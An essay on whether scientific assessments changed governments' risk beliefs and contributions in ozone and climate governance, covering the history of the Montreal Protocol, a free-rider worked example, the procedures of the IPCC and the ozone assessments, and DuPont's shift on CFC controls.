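# Whether Scientific Assessment Brought States' Risk Beliefs Together in Ozone and Climate Governance

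## How shared science could change what states contribute

Governments have tried to limit both ozone layer depletion and climate change by treaty. For both, they rely on scientific assessments, which are organised reviews in which experts judge the state of knowledge without doing new research. The results differ greatly. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls ozone-destroying chemicals, in 1987, and almost all permitted production of the main ones ended in January 2010, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose member governments commission and approve climate assessments, has reported since 1990, but national climate pledges still fall short of the goals that governments have agreed. A common explanation is that scientists presented a united view on ozone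 and governments acted on it. Whether that is right depends on what an assessment can change about how a government acts.

### Two harms and their causes

About 90% of atmospheric ozone lies in the stratosphere, which begins some 10 kilometres up. This ozone absorbs ultraviolet sunlight, so when the ozone layer thins, more ultraviolet reaches the ground. NOAA lists the consequences as more skin cancer and cataracts, weaker immune systems, and damage to crops and ecosystems.

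Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigeration, foams and solvents. They hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they last long enough to drift upward; one of them, CFC-12, has a lifetime of more than a century. In the stratosphere, according to NOAA's *What are the reactive halogen gases that destroy stratospheric ozone?*, ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them up, and this sets off the reactions that release chlorine in a form that attacks ozone. Two reactions then repeat:

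Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom (Cl) removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃). That oxygen atom then combines with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to react again. Each cycle turns one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. According to NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?*, a single chlorine atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Ozone loss can be much faster over the poles. Clouds that form in the extreme winter cold convert inactive chlorine compounds into chlorine monoxide (ClO), and when sunlight returns, related reactions can remove 2 to 3% of the ozone in a day.

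The Earth absorbs sunlight and sends energy back to space as thermal radiation, and in a stable climate the two flows balance. Carbon dioxide, methane and similar gases absorb part of the outgoing radiation, so less energy leaves than arrives, and the planet warms until it radiates enough to restore the balance. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, a set of plain-language answers from the IPCC's sixth assessment, Allan, Arias and colleagues put the imbalance since the 1970s at just over half a watt per square metre. Between 1971 and 2018, this added up to about 25 times all the primary energy that people used. The ocean has taken up 91% of the excess energy since the 1970s. They also report that doubling carbon dioxide would very probably warm the planet by between 2°C and 5°C in the long run, with a best estimate of 3°C, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

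CFCs came from a short list of products, while greenhouse gases come from most of the economy, since their sources, as the IPCC notes, include burning fossil fuels, clearing forests and farming. This difference affects how much it costs to stop emissions, and it would remain even if scientists understood both problems perfectly.

### Why certainty does not remove free-riding

An intact ozone layer and a stable climate are public goods, because nobody can shut a country out of the benefits and one country benefiting leaves no less for the others. The benefits are shared because the gases that cause the damage spread around the world. Carbon dioxide is what the IPCC calls a "well-mixed" greenhouse gas, so a tonne emitted in Lagos raises the global concentration as much as a tonne emitted in Lyon. CFCs spread in much the same way because they last so long.

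A country that cuts its emissions therefore pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone. This invites free-riding, or enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. A government that fully accepts the danger faces the same temptation to free-ride as one that doubts the science or doesn't know it.

### The chain from finding to contribution

Suppose an expert panel measures a fall in ozone over Europe. This is a physical finding, a claim about how nature behaves. A health ministry reads it and estimates how much more skin cancer is likely. This estimate is the government's risk belief, its view of how likely and how severe the harm is. A finance ministry then judges how much it is worth to avoid the extra cancers. This is damage valuation, which estimates the loss in money or welfare from a physical change after weighing time, risk and who suffers. The best-known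 dispute here is how heavily to discount later losses. Diplomats then argue at a conference for a freeze on CFC production, which may be more or less than their government privately wants. This is the government's negotiating position. Finally, parliament may ban CFCs in spray cans. Of these steps, only the ban is a contribution, meaning something the state actually does for the shared goal.

Shared science can fail to change what a state contributes at any step between the physical finding and the contribution. A physical-science assessment states the finding and the degree of confidence in it, and can directly change officials' beliefs about risk if they read and trust it. Reviews of impacts and technology can also correct a government's estimates of the damage or the cost of a remedy. But panels of scientists have no special authority over how much a government should care about losses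 to foreigners or people not yet born, and they do not decide who pays.

In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on experts and diplomacy, Haas (1992) describes epistemic communities, networks of experts who gain influence inside governments and who share values, causal beliefs, policy aims and tests of what counts as valid knowledge. He argues that officials who do not understand a technical problem cannot tell what their state's interest in it is, so they turn to specialists, who either tell them or point out the features of the problem that let them work it out. If the specialists also gain power inside ministries and international secretariats, their views become routine there, and science would then change what a state wants as well as what it believes.

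Haas himself acknowledges that how far states follow such networks still depends strongly on how power is distributed among those states. One study in the same issue, on economic planning after the Second World War, suggests that experts could agree only on matters remote from politics. Haas's account also fits the chain better than it may seem to. The influence he describes depends on people who hold posts and have allies, so a report that reaches a ministry without such people may change beliefs without changing policy. Where policy does follow an assessment, the scientists working in the ministry may have influenced it more than the report did.

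### A worked example

Let abating one unit of emissions cost a country c = 10 and, if the harm is real, save that country b. Let p be the probability that its government gives to the harm being real. The expected saving is p × b, so a government that counts only its own gains and losses acts alone when pb > c, or

p > c/b.

Here p is risk belief, and c is the abatement cost, meaning the country's cost of reducing the emissions that cause the harm. The saving b combines ecological vulnerability, meaning how much the country stands to lose, with the value its government places on that loss. An assessment that finds greater physical harm can raise b somewhat, but the government still decides how to value the loss.

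If b = 20, the threshold is 10/20 = 0.5. A sceptical government with p = 0.2 expects to save 4 by spending 10, so it does nothing. If a persuasive assessment raises its p to 0.9, the expected saving rises to 18 and it acts. This is the common account of what happened with ozone.

With b = 2 the threshold is 5, which no probability can reach. Even a government certain of the harm would be spending 10 to save 2. Yet if twenty countries are in this position, each unit abated saves them 40 between them, four times its cost. If all twenty abate one unit, each pays 10 and saves 40, a net gain of 30. A country that leaves the work to the other nineteen does better, because it saves 38 and pays nothing. If every government reasons this way, none abates, even though they all agree about the science.

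Cost can do the work of belief. Cut c to 3 with b at 20 and the threshold drops to 0.15, so the sceptic at p = 0.2 now acts without having changed its mind. Anyone who saw only that an assessment came out and a policy changed might well credit the assessment. (At b = 2 even this cheaper abatement leaves a threshold of 1.5. Such a country acts alone only once a unit costs less than 2.)

The example omits bargaining, which can make belief decisive again. Suppose the twenty countries with b = 2 and c = 10 negotiate a treaty under which each abates only if all do. Each government now compares an expected saving of 40p with a cost of 10, and signs if p exceeds 0.25. A sceptical government that puts p at 0.2 refuses, so an assessment could decide whether there is a treaty. After signing, each government is still tempted to cheat and take 38 instead of 30. Reciprocity, which the example also omits,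 restrains cheating only to the extent that other countries notice it and stop abating in response.

The example also assumes that every unit is equally valuable, with no thresholds in the harm. If damage jumps once emissions pass some level, the unit that keeps emissions below that level is worth far more than 2, and a country that believes its own unit is the critical one may act alone. The example also treats a government as a single actor that both bears c and gains b. In most countries, industries bear c while citizens gain b, and the industries tend to be better organised.

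### Who writes the assessments and who approves them

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years from 1990, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene expert panels for these reviews. The three panels cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Scientists produced the major ozone reports of 1981 and 1985 under the auspices of UN bodies before the treaty created this obligation.

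NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) describes how the science panel produced the tenth report in the series. Governments set its questions at a 2019 meeting in Rome and could suggest experts from their own countries, but scientists did the rest of the work. A steering committee proposed authors and reviewers, about 230 scientists from 30 countries took part, and more than 100 reviewers sent in over 3,500 comments on the first drafts. In July 2022, 74 steering-committee members, authors, reviewers, review editors and invited experts met in Geneva and approved the executive summary line by line. No delegations voted on behalf of governments. The method had changed little since NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1994), when 80 participants at a meeting in the Swiss Alps settled the chapters and prepared the summary themselves.

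Governments take part in nearly every stage of an IPCC report. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), government representatives decide whether to write a report and agree its outline. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected officers of each working group choose among the nominees. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Governments then comment again on the Summary for Policymakers, a short text that they approve line by line with the scientists present.

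Governments give the chapters a lighter endorsement, which the IPCC calls acceptance. It means they find the text comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through it line by line. The authors stay responsible for the content, and the cover carries a notice that the working group has accepted the report "but not approved in detail". The summary can still affect the chapters, because once a chapter is accepted, the authors may make only small edits and changes that bring it into line with the summary.

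Drawing on interviews with participants, Hughes finds in *The Politics of Approval* that the approval sessions look much like a continuation of the climate negotiations. One difference is that the report's authors judge whether each proposed change fits the underlying report, which makes it hard for a government to add a claim that the science does not support. Removing claims is easier, and some sentences do become vaguer or disappear. An IPCC summary therefore contains the parts of the scientists' work that all governments could accept, and the chapters are a better guide to what the scientists thought. An ozone summary reflects only the scientists' views, so its approval is not evidence of what any government believed.

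### How to tell what a government believes

A government's belief about a risk is distinct from the position it argues in negotiations, and nobody can observe that belief directly. The available evidence comes from public statements, approved texts, domestic measures and internal papers, and each of these sources has faults.

Public statements are plentiful, but ministers make them to voters, industries and rival delegations, so they may not reflect what a government believes. A government that wants to avoid cuts has reason to express doubts it does not hold, and one that wants credit abroad can easily profess alarm it does not feel. A statement is better evidence of belief when it hurts the speaker's own case.

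A government's approval of particular sentences is not clear evidence that it believes them. Hughes recounts that, during the IPCC's first assessment in 1990, the American delegation wanted the uncertainty of the science emphasised, the Soviet delegation wanted caveats and a mention of possible benefits to agriculture, and Brazil's delegates brought a new study that disputed the draft's account of how much tropical deforestation contributed. Each request suited the country that made it, but each may also have been sincere. Consent is no easier to interpret, because a delegation may let a sentence pass when it is isolated or exhausted. The session that approved the overall synthesis ended a day late, at four in the morning, with most of the delegates shouting at each other around the podium. The IPCC now publishes governments' review comments with the authors' replies, so readers can see which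 sentences a government contested, but the officials who write those comments have the same interests to protect as the delegates do.

Domestic measures cost money and are harder to fake, but governments may adopt them for other reasons. A government may build wind farms to clean the air or import less fuel, and may tax petrol to raise revenue. Inaction is even harder to interpret, because the country with b = 2 does nothing despite being fully convinced of the risk.

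Internal papers, such as cabinet memoranda and instructions to delegates, are probably the best evidence of what governments believe, because officials write them for colleagues who have to act on them. They usually become public decades later, if at all, and open governments release far more than closed ones, so they are most available for countries that are already well documented. A memorandum also gives only one ministry's view, and officials may have written it to win an argument with another ministry.

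## The ozone assessments, the Antarctic ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol, 1974–1988

The dates of the period's scientific assessments only partly support the claim that unified science produced the Montreal Protocol. If that claim were right, scientists should have agreed about the danger before governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987.

### A hypothesis and its shifting estimates

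In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, University of Michigan scientists studying emissions from NASA rockets, worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could keep destroying ozone for decades, but they thought there was very little chlorine there. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as a large source in a *Nature* paper of June 1974. Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator of the treaty, recounts this history in his testimony to the US Senate, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). Molina and Rowland had a chemical mechanism and a forecast, but nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The Los Angeles Times article *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) reported their forecast that CFCs could eventually destroy 20 to 30% of the ozone layer.

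Later forecasts came from computer models, which were usually run with constant CFC emissions to calculate how much ozone would be lost by the time the atmosphere reached a new balance. The US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the federal government, published four estimates in eight years. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gives the first two as 7.5% in 1976 and 16.5% in 1979, with half of the larger loss expected within 30 years. The Academy's committees took extra time on the third, *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (National Research Council, 1982), to consider the results of an international workshop, and arrived at the workshop's range of 5 to 9%. The fourth estimate, in February 1984, was 2 to 4%.

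In *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of the 1985 international assessment, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues trace such swings mainly to changes in the models' chemistry. Laboratories had measured reaction rates more accurately, and modellers had added reactions they had earlier overlooked. The Academy's figure therefore fell by at least three-quarters between 1979 and 1984 without any matching change in the atmosphere.

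Measurements from the 1970s showed no clear loss of ozone. In 1981 the chemical industry sent the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) three statistical analyses of ozone in that decade, one of them by the CFC producer DuPont. All three found slight increases that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. NASA's *Present State Of Knowledge Of The Upper Atmosphere* (1984) put the global change over the decade at +0.4% ± 1.4%. NASA also reported that if methane, carbon dioxide and other gases kept rising along with CFCs, models predicted mostly increases in total ozone for the next few decades. Taken at face value, the science of early 1984 gave governments little reason to act quickly.

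Governments had interpreted even the highest estimate differently. A UNEP committee meeting in Paris in November 1979 considered new reports from the Academy and Britain's Department of the Environment, according to UNEP's *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and Its Impacts* (1979). The Academy had just doubled its forecast. Jacobs writes that a British government report said scientists understood ozone depletion too poorly for such figures to mean much.

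American policy did not follow the Academy closely either. The Academy's 1976 report accepted the Molina–Rowland hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation. A month later, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, two federal agencies proposed phasing CFCs out of aerosols anyway, and a ban on that use followed in October 1978.

### What scientists could tell the negotiators

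The international assessment of 1985 was much larger than any of these. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year under American leadership and produced three volumes totaling nearly 1,100 pages, by Benedick's count. NOAA's chronology of the ozone treaties lists no other international assessment between then and the signing of the Montreal Protocol.

For the forecasts, Johnston and colleagues gave modellers a common set of scenarios and reaction rates, so that differences between results would no longer come from the assumed chemistry. Six groups ran models that represented altitude but not latitude. One group was at DuPont, so the industry's results appeared in the same tables as Harvard's.

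With emissions constant at 1980 levels and no change in other gases, the models projected an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 9%, up again from the Academy's 2 to 4%. But other gases were changing. With methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide also rising, the models projected anything from almost no change to a loss of about 5% if stratospheric chlorine reached 8 parts per billion, roughly where constant emissions would take it. At 15 parts per billion, roughly the result of doubling emissions, the projected loss was 3.5 to 14%. The projections depended heavily on future CFC sales, which atmospheric chemists could not predict.

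In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, a treaty that provided for ozone research but did not control CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two British colleagues reported in *Nature* that ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. Measured levels in September and October were about 40% lower than in the 1960s. The paper's title attributed the loss to an interaction between chlorine and nitrogen compounds, but this was the scientists' interpretation. Benedick recounts that the group had hesitated to publish because the result seemed so incredible. He adds that American and Japanese satellite data had not alerted anyone because the software rejected readings far below what the models predicted. In August 1985, a NASA scientist presented satellite images that confirmed the ozone hole.

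UNEP prepared two summaries in 1986 and issued both on 1 December as background papers for the working group that was to draft the protocol. UNEP's *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Modification* (1986) dates from February. The other, which UNEP (1986) described as a policy support document, was drafted at a two-day meeting in London in August. Together they are the best record of what the scientists told delegates at the start of the talks.

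The August paper gives three scenarios, all of which assume that the other gases keep rising. If CFC emissions stayed constant, total ozone would hardly change, because methane and carbon dioxide would offset the effect of the chlorine. If emissions grew by up to 1.5% a year, the loss would stay below 3% over the next 70 years. If they grew by 3% a year, the loss would reach 10% after 70 years and would be accelerating. The February paper reports that production of the two main CFCs rose by more than 7% in 1984, but only back to about its 1977 level. A forecast of either fast or slow growth was easy to defend from those figures.

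The summaries also gave delegates reasons for concern that a global average does not show. Because CFCs last so long, ozone would take decades or centuries to recover after emissions stopped. Losses would be larger near the poles. One model that included latitude projected an 11% spring loss at 80 degrees north by 2030 even with no growth in CFC emissions, although this calculation left out the rise in carbon dioxide.

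The August paper reported no significant trend in total ozone between 1970 and 1984. It accepted the Antarctic measurements but said that existing models had not predicted the loss and could not explain it. The cause might be chemical or a change in atmospheric circulation. Until scientists knew the cause, they could not tell whether the hole was an early sign of global damage or something peculiar to Antarctica.

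The paper was falsely reassuring in one respect. Some had feared a "chlorine catastrophe", in which ozone loss would suddenly accelerate once chlorine passed some level. UNEP's drafters reported that in improved models the loss stayed proportional to chlorine up to at least 25 parts per billion, so they no longer considered this a danger. According to Benedick's later account, ozone over Antarctica had collapsed once chlorine exceeded about 2 parts per billion. The paper therefore already contained evidence of a threshold, but nobody yet knew that this evidence bore on the drafters' assurance.

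### The hole in the talks and in the newspapers

Benedick's testimony supports a weaker claim than the one writers on the treaty often make, that negotiators deliberately left the ozone hole out of the talks. He says that most scientists considered the hole an anomaly during the negotiations, since it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. He also says he insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the scientific case, so that opponents could not use an exaggeration against it. This explains why the American argument did not rest on the hole. He describes no agreement among delegations to exclude it, and all of them had been given UNEP papers that mentioned it.

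Newspapers had no reason for such restraint. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) cites an August 1986 *Wall Street Journal* story headlined "Ozone Demise Quickens Despite '78 Ban on Spray Propellant". On 6 September 1987, ten days before the Montreal Protocol was signed, Britain's *Observer* ran the headline "Cancer-Causing Hole in the Sky Is Man-Made". The main Antarctic expedition had not yet reported its findings.

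Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, argues that the hole changed how people pictured the problem, from a fabric slowly wearing thin to something sudden, and that it concentrated policymakers' attention because nobody had expected it. This is plausible, and the hole could then have influenced delegates who never cited it, through voters and legislators at home. But the headlines are evidence of what editors printed, and neither Grundmann nor Benedick measures how far the hole moved opinion.

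### The fight inside the Reagan administration

By June 1986 discussion had moved from the chemistry of ozone loss to its effects. That month UNEP and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held a conference on the health and environmental effects of ozone loss and climate change, and UNEP also planned economic workshops. On 3 November the State Department set out its principles for an international protocol. The United States then pressed for strong controls, alongside Canada, the Nordic countries and a few others. The European Community was the main opponent.

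American law made this position easier to reach. In 1977 Congress had authorised the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger health, which meant the agency did not have to prove that CFCs were destroying ozone. In the terms of the worked example above, Congress had set a fairly low probability of harm as the threshold for action, years before anyone saw the hole. Some senators wanted to go further. Haas notes that John Chafee, who had introduced bills on the subject, asked Benedick at a May 1987 hearing whether the bills were helping him get a strong treaty, and Benedick said they were.

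The administration itself was divided. Late in the talks, by Benedick's account, some officials tried to reverse the American position and have him dismissed. They belittled the science, and they also claimed that people could deal with the problem by wearing cowboy hats and sunglasses. This second argument does not really dispute the science, since hats are only a remedy if more ultraviolet is reaching the ground. It is about valuation: the officials were suggesting that Americans could avoid the damage more cheaply than industry could give up CFCs. (Crops and plankton would have had to manage without hats.)

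Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the idea, and President Reagan eventually decided in favour of strong controls. Benedick was a party to this quarrel and his opponents wanted his job, so his description of them calls for some caution. Even so, his account is evidence against a simple version of his own thesis, because officials in one government had access to the same assessments and drew opposite conclusions, and the president had to settle the matter with a political decision.

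The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to cut their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 50% from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. It gave developing countries ten more years.

### What scientists established after the signing

While delegates were settling the final text, an expedition was under way in Antarctica to find out what caused the hole. More than 100 scientists had gone south in August 1987, according to Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* (1988). Some flew through or above the region in a DC-8 and a converted U-2 spy plane, and others used balloons and ground instruments. They measured the chemicals that the rival theories predicted, which could show whether the cause was chemical or a change in circulation. The first results, released about two weeks after the signing, showed high levels of active chlorine and the worst spring ozone loss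 so far. In October the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told Congress that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely responsible, and he called for immediate further cuts.

A second claim from 1985, based on satellite data, was that ozone had been falling worldwide by about 1% a year since 1979. NASA set up the Ozone Trends Panel with four other bodies in October 1986 to check this claim and the Antarctic one. Earlier assessments had mostly reviewed published work, whereas the panel's scientists reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite records themselves. They announced their conclusions in March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, and set them out in WMO's *Report of the International Ozone Trends Panel 1988* (1988).

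The satellite claim was wrong. A plate in the instruments had degraded in orbit, and the earlier analysts had made unjustified assumptions about how fast. After correcting the satellite data against ground stations, the Trends Panel found that ozone had fallen by 2 to 3% over most of the globe between 1978 and 1985, and judged that falling solar output had contributed significantly.

The ground records, which went back further, did show a loss. After allowing for natural cycles, the panel found that average ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0% from 1969 to 1986. The winter decline was 2.3 to 6.2%, compared with the 0.8 to 2.0% that models had predicted for nearly the same latitudes. The records were not good enough for a similar estimate in the tropics, or in the southern hemisphere outside Antarctica.

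Grundmann argues that the panel agreed that ozone was declining globally but not on the causes, citing the political scientist Karen Litfin. The panel's report supports this for the northern mid-latitudes, since the panel concluded only that the changes there "may be due wholly, or in part" to trace gases, mainly CFCs. But he is mistaken about Antarctica. The panel wrote that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates that manmade chlorine species are primarily responsible" for the ozone loss inside the polar vortex, the mass of cold air that winter winds isolate over the continent.

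Benedick errs in the opposite direction. He told the Senate that the panel had implicated CFCs and halons, the related bromine compounds, "beyond dispute", in a passage covering both the Antarctic and northern losses. The panel was less sure about the north. The people who negotiated the 50% cut had neither of the panel's findings.

### Did the science produce the treaty?

The dates show that governments did not act on proof of damage. Benedick told the Senate that the case for controls had rested on "unproven scientific theories", that 30 years of measurements had shown no meaningful ozone loss over the mid-latitudes, and that the available ultraviolet readings had fallen. He says the prerequisite for agreement was a body of data and analysis that all the governments accepted.

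Grundmann counts Benedick among those who attribute the Montreal Protocol to scientific consensus, and he objects that the most important report came a year too late. The objection is sound against anyone who thinks scientists had agreed by 1987 that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, but it is weaker against Benedick's actual claim. By 1986, scientists from several countries, including one from DuPont, had agreed on what they could not explain, and also that if CFC emissions kept growing, they would eventually cause serious ozone losses.

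The conditional forecast does not easily explain the size of the cut, however. On UNEP's central assumptions, a worldwide freeze would have kept total ozone roughly constant, so a delegate who relied only on those figures could have stopped at a freeze. Gaps in the treaty's coverage explain part of the difference. Developing countries could increase their use for a time, and some chlorine compounds outside the treaty were growing by 7 to 10% a year, so halving CFCs in rich countries fell some way short of halving the world's chlorine emissions. Methane was also too poorly understood to count on. But deciding how much margin to leave for these factors required a judgement about acceptable risk, which the assessments did not include. Nor did the United States need a frightening forecast to support the cut, because the 5 to 9% ozone loss forecast in 1985 was well below the Academy's 1979 forecast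 of 16.5%.

Edward Parson, in his history of the ozone regime, credits the 1985–86 assessment with narrowing what governments and firms could still dispute. The assessment's contents support this view. DuPont's model had run the same scenarios as the others, so the industry could not easily dismiss the whole exercise as speculation, and the remaining argument was about growth rates and other gases. The timing also fits, since an American alliance of about 500 CFC producers and users accepted international controls in September 1986, after the assessment and three months before formal talks began. But the ozone hole had become public in the same period, so the timing alone cannot separate the assessment's effect from the hole's.

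Litfin argues that how people framed the knowledge mattered more than how far they agreed on it. UNEP's August paper shows how much room there was for different framings. A government opposed to controls could point to the constant-emissions scenario and the missing trend. One in favour could point to the 3% growth, century-long lifetimes and unexplained hole in the same paper, and argue against waiting. Delegations did read the shared science in these different ways. The hole strengthened the second reading even before its cause was known, because it proved that the models could miss something large. Litfin's view explains better than Benedick's why the American officials disagreed with one another. But it is harder to test, because almost any outcome is compatible with some frame having won, and the frames that appealed to each side also suited its interests.

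Drawing on more than 35 interviews and on UNEP and State Department files, Haas argues that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, persuaded individuals and took over some decision-making channels. The documents show some of this overlap between scientific and policy work. Robert Watson, who chaired the Trends Panel, also helped draft UNEP's policy paper of August 1986. During the 1987 talks, UNEP convened scientists to compare different models' predictions for various CFC control strategies, which tied the modelling closely to the negotiations. The network did not control US policy, though, since its opponents were able to take the dispute as far as the president.

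Haas claims that the community had its greatest effect by influencing the United States and DuPont, whose decisions then changed the situation for everyone else. The case is fairly good for the US government, although Congress had set the low standard of proof in 1977 and Reagan made the final decision. The case is less clear for DuPont. Its scientists knew the models firsthand, and one of its science advisers, Mack McFarland, sat on the Trends Panel. But American producers had already lost part of their market because of the aerosol ban, while their European rivals had kept theirs, so the American companies had a commercial reason to want controls that applied to everyone.

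## Why CFC producers changed sides

DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, owned more than half of American production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. It resisted controls for over a decade, then supported a global limit in September 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. If evidence persuaded the company, the assessments changed national contributions partly by winning over the industry best placed to block them. The assessments deserve less credit if DuPont backed controls because it expected to profit from them.

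### The pledge and the spray-can ban

In 1975 DuPont officials promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Meanwhile, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997), the company asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for research that the industry was funding, and warned that businesses tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. That July a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile profile by Greenpeace.

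The pledge left DuPont to decide which research was credible. In 1979, when the Academy's forecast of ozone loss was at its highest, the company was still pointing out that nobody had detected any. That was true, but it implied a much higher standard of proof than Congress had set for the EPA two years earlier.

Consumers moved faster than regulators. In 1975 SC Johnson, a large maker of household products, announced that it would drop CFC propellants. Other companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Replacing the propellant was easy because hydrocarbon sprays, pumps and roll-ons were already available and cheap. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), almost every American company had switched before the federal ban of 1978.

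Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20% of the global market when they lost the aerosol trade. European producers kept their aerosol trade because their governments rejected a ban. American factories could now make more CFCs than they could sell, so producers could not raise prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. The American ban held down world production only briefly. The Clinton White House's *Environmental Quality* reports that output began climbing again as manufacturers found new uses for CFCs.

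### Substitutes that nobody would buy

DuPont spent some $70 million looking for CFC replacements in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It published its findings in 1980, which DuPont (1986) later summarised: several compounds would work in some existing uses of CFCs but not in all.

In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend controls beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to resist. The threat soon passed because the Reagan administration disliked regulation and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecasts of ozone loss. Producers ended their research programmes around 1981, by which time they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023).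 Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Refrigerator makers had no reason to pay several times as much for a coolant while CFCs were legal.

### The decisions of 1986 and 1988

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began a systematic review of the science, using models and assumptions similar to those of the international assessment published the year before. Unlike atmospheric chemists, they also had a good idea of future sales. The industry's production figures showed that refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales, and DuPont expected growth of several per cent a year to continue indefinitely.

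Steed and McFarland concluded that this growth would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tried, and that producers should hold output at existing levels. Senior managers agreed. The recommendation followed closely from the shared science, since the scenarios in UNEP's August summary supported the same conclusion.

Steed also had a political reason. He and the Alliance's director thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont waited for the Alliance to endorse international limits, which it did in September 1986, and then announced its own support. Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, wrote that the company had updated its earlier work on substitutes and would share its assessment with the EPA and customers. DuPont also resumed its research on substitutes. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough.

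During the treaty talks, DuPont said that the science justified a limit on CFCs but not an immediate cut. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company accepted the 50% cut because the likely alternative was a stricter American law, and because US officials could assure it that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

When the Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings in March 1988, Steed and McFarland, the panel's only industry member, recommended that DuPont curtail production. In less than a week, senior managers agreed to end it. A company witness later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Heckert said that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act". In *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (1988), Glas also attributed the company's changes of position to the best available science, and set the turn of the century as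 the date for a complete phase-out.

### Evidence or profit

Maxwell and Briscoe offer a commercial explanation. The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give its large customers heavy discounts. Producers expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. Making them took difficult chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont would face fewer competitors and could hope for higher margins. Buyers could absorb the increase, because the coolant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But they would not pay it voluntarily, so the substitutes would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs.

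In 1987 the EPA asked a team of experts from five countries what the substitutes would cost to produce. As Andersen and colleagues report, the answer was three to five times the cost of CFCs, which then sold for between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram. If both estimates were about right, the gap between production cost and selling price left room for a good profit. Glas's division certainly saw one. In 1988 its head spoke of "a billion-pound market", a remark that Dialogue Earth quotes as evidence that the company backed regulation for commercial reasons. (He presumably meant pounds in weight.)

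This explanation has limits. By Falkner's figures, CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so the company as a whole had little to gain from selling substitutes, though losing the CFC business would also have hurt it little. The plan also worked less well than managers had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs in 1990 and set limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that still contain some chlorine. Many customers stopped using such chemicals altogether. But these results are weak evidence of DuPont's motive, which depends on what the company expected in 1986.

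DuPont's decisions of 1986 and 1988 cannot show whether evidence or profit changed its position, because both favoured controls by then. Its statement about the week in March 1988 may be accurate and still prove little, since managers had already committed to substitutes two years earlier. The most useful documents would be the financial forecasts managers saw in 1986 alongside the scientific review. If the forecasts showed a loss and managers backed a limit anyway, DuPont's account would be much stronger. It would be much weaker if managers had approved the plan for substitutes before Steed and McFarland reported.

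Without those papers, the best evidence comes from times when the two motives favoured different actions, or when only one of them changed. Much of the commercial case already existed in 1981. DuPont had lost its aerosol customers, prices were flat and chemists had identified replacements, yet the company dropped its research instead of asking for a global limit. Profit alone therefore does not explain why it changed its position in 1986. By then, the scientific forecast had changed and the ozone hole had been discovered, and regulation had become more likely, in good part because of these two developments.

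HCFCs were a harder test of DuPont's claim to follow the science, because new warnings about them threatened its own investments. By 1988 some scientists thought that HCFC-22, the most widely used, might soon prove unacceptable. DuPont expanded production and lobbied to keep HCFCs on the market for as long as possible. It argued, reasonably, that without them users would keep using CFCs. By 1991 it accepted controls on the most damaging HCFCs, but it was far slower to give up HCFCs than CFCs.

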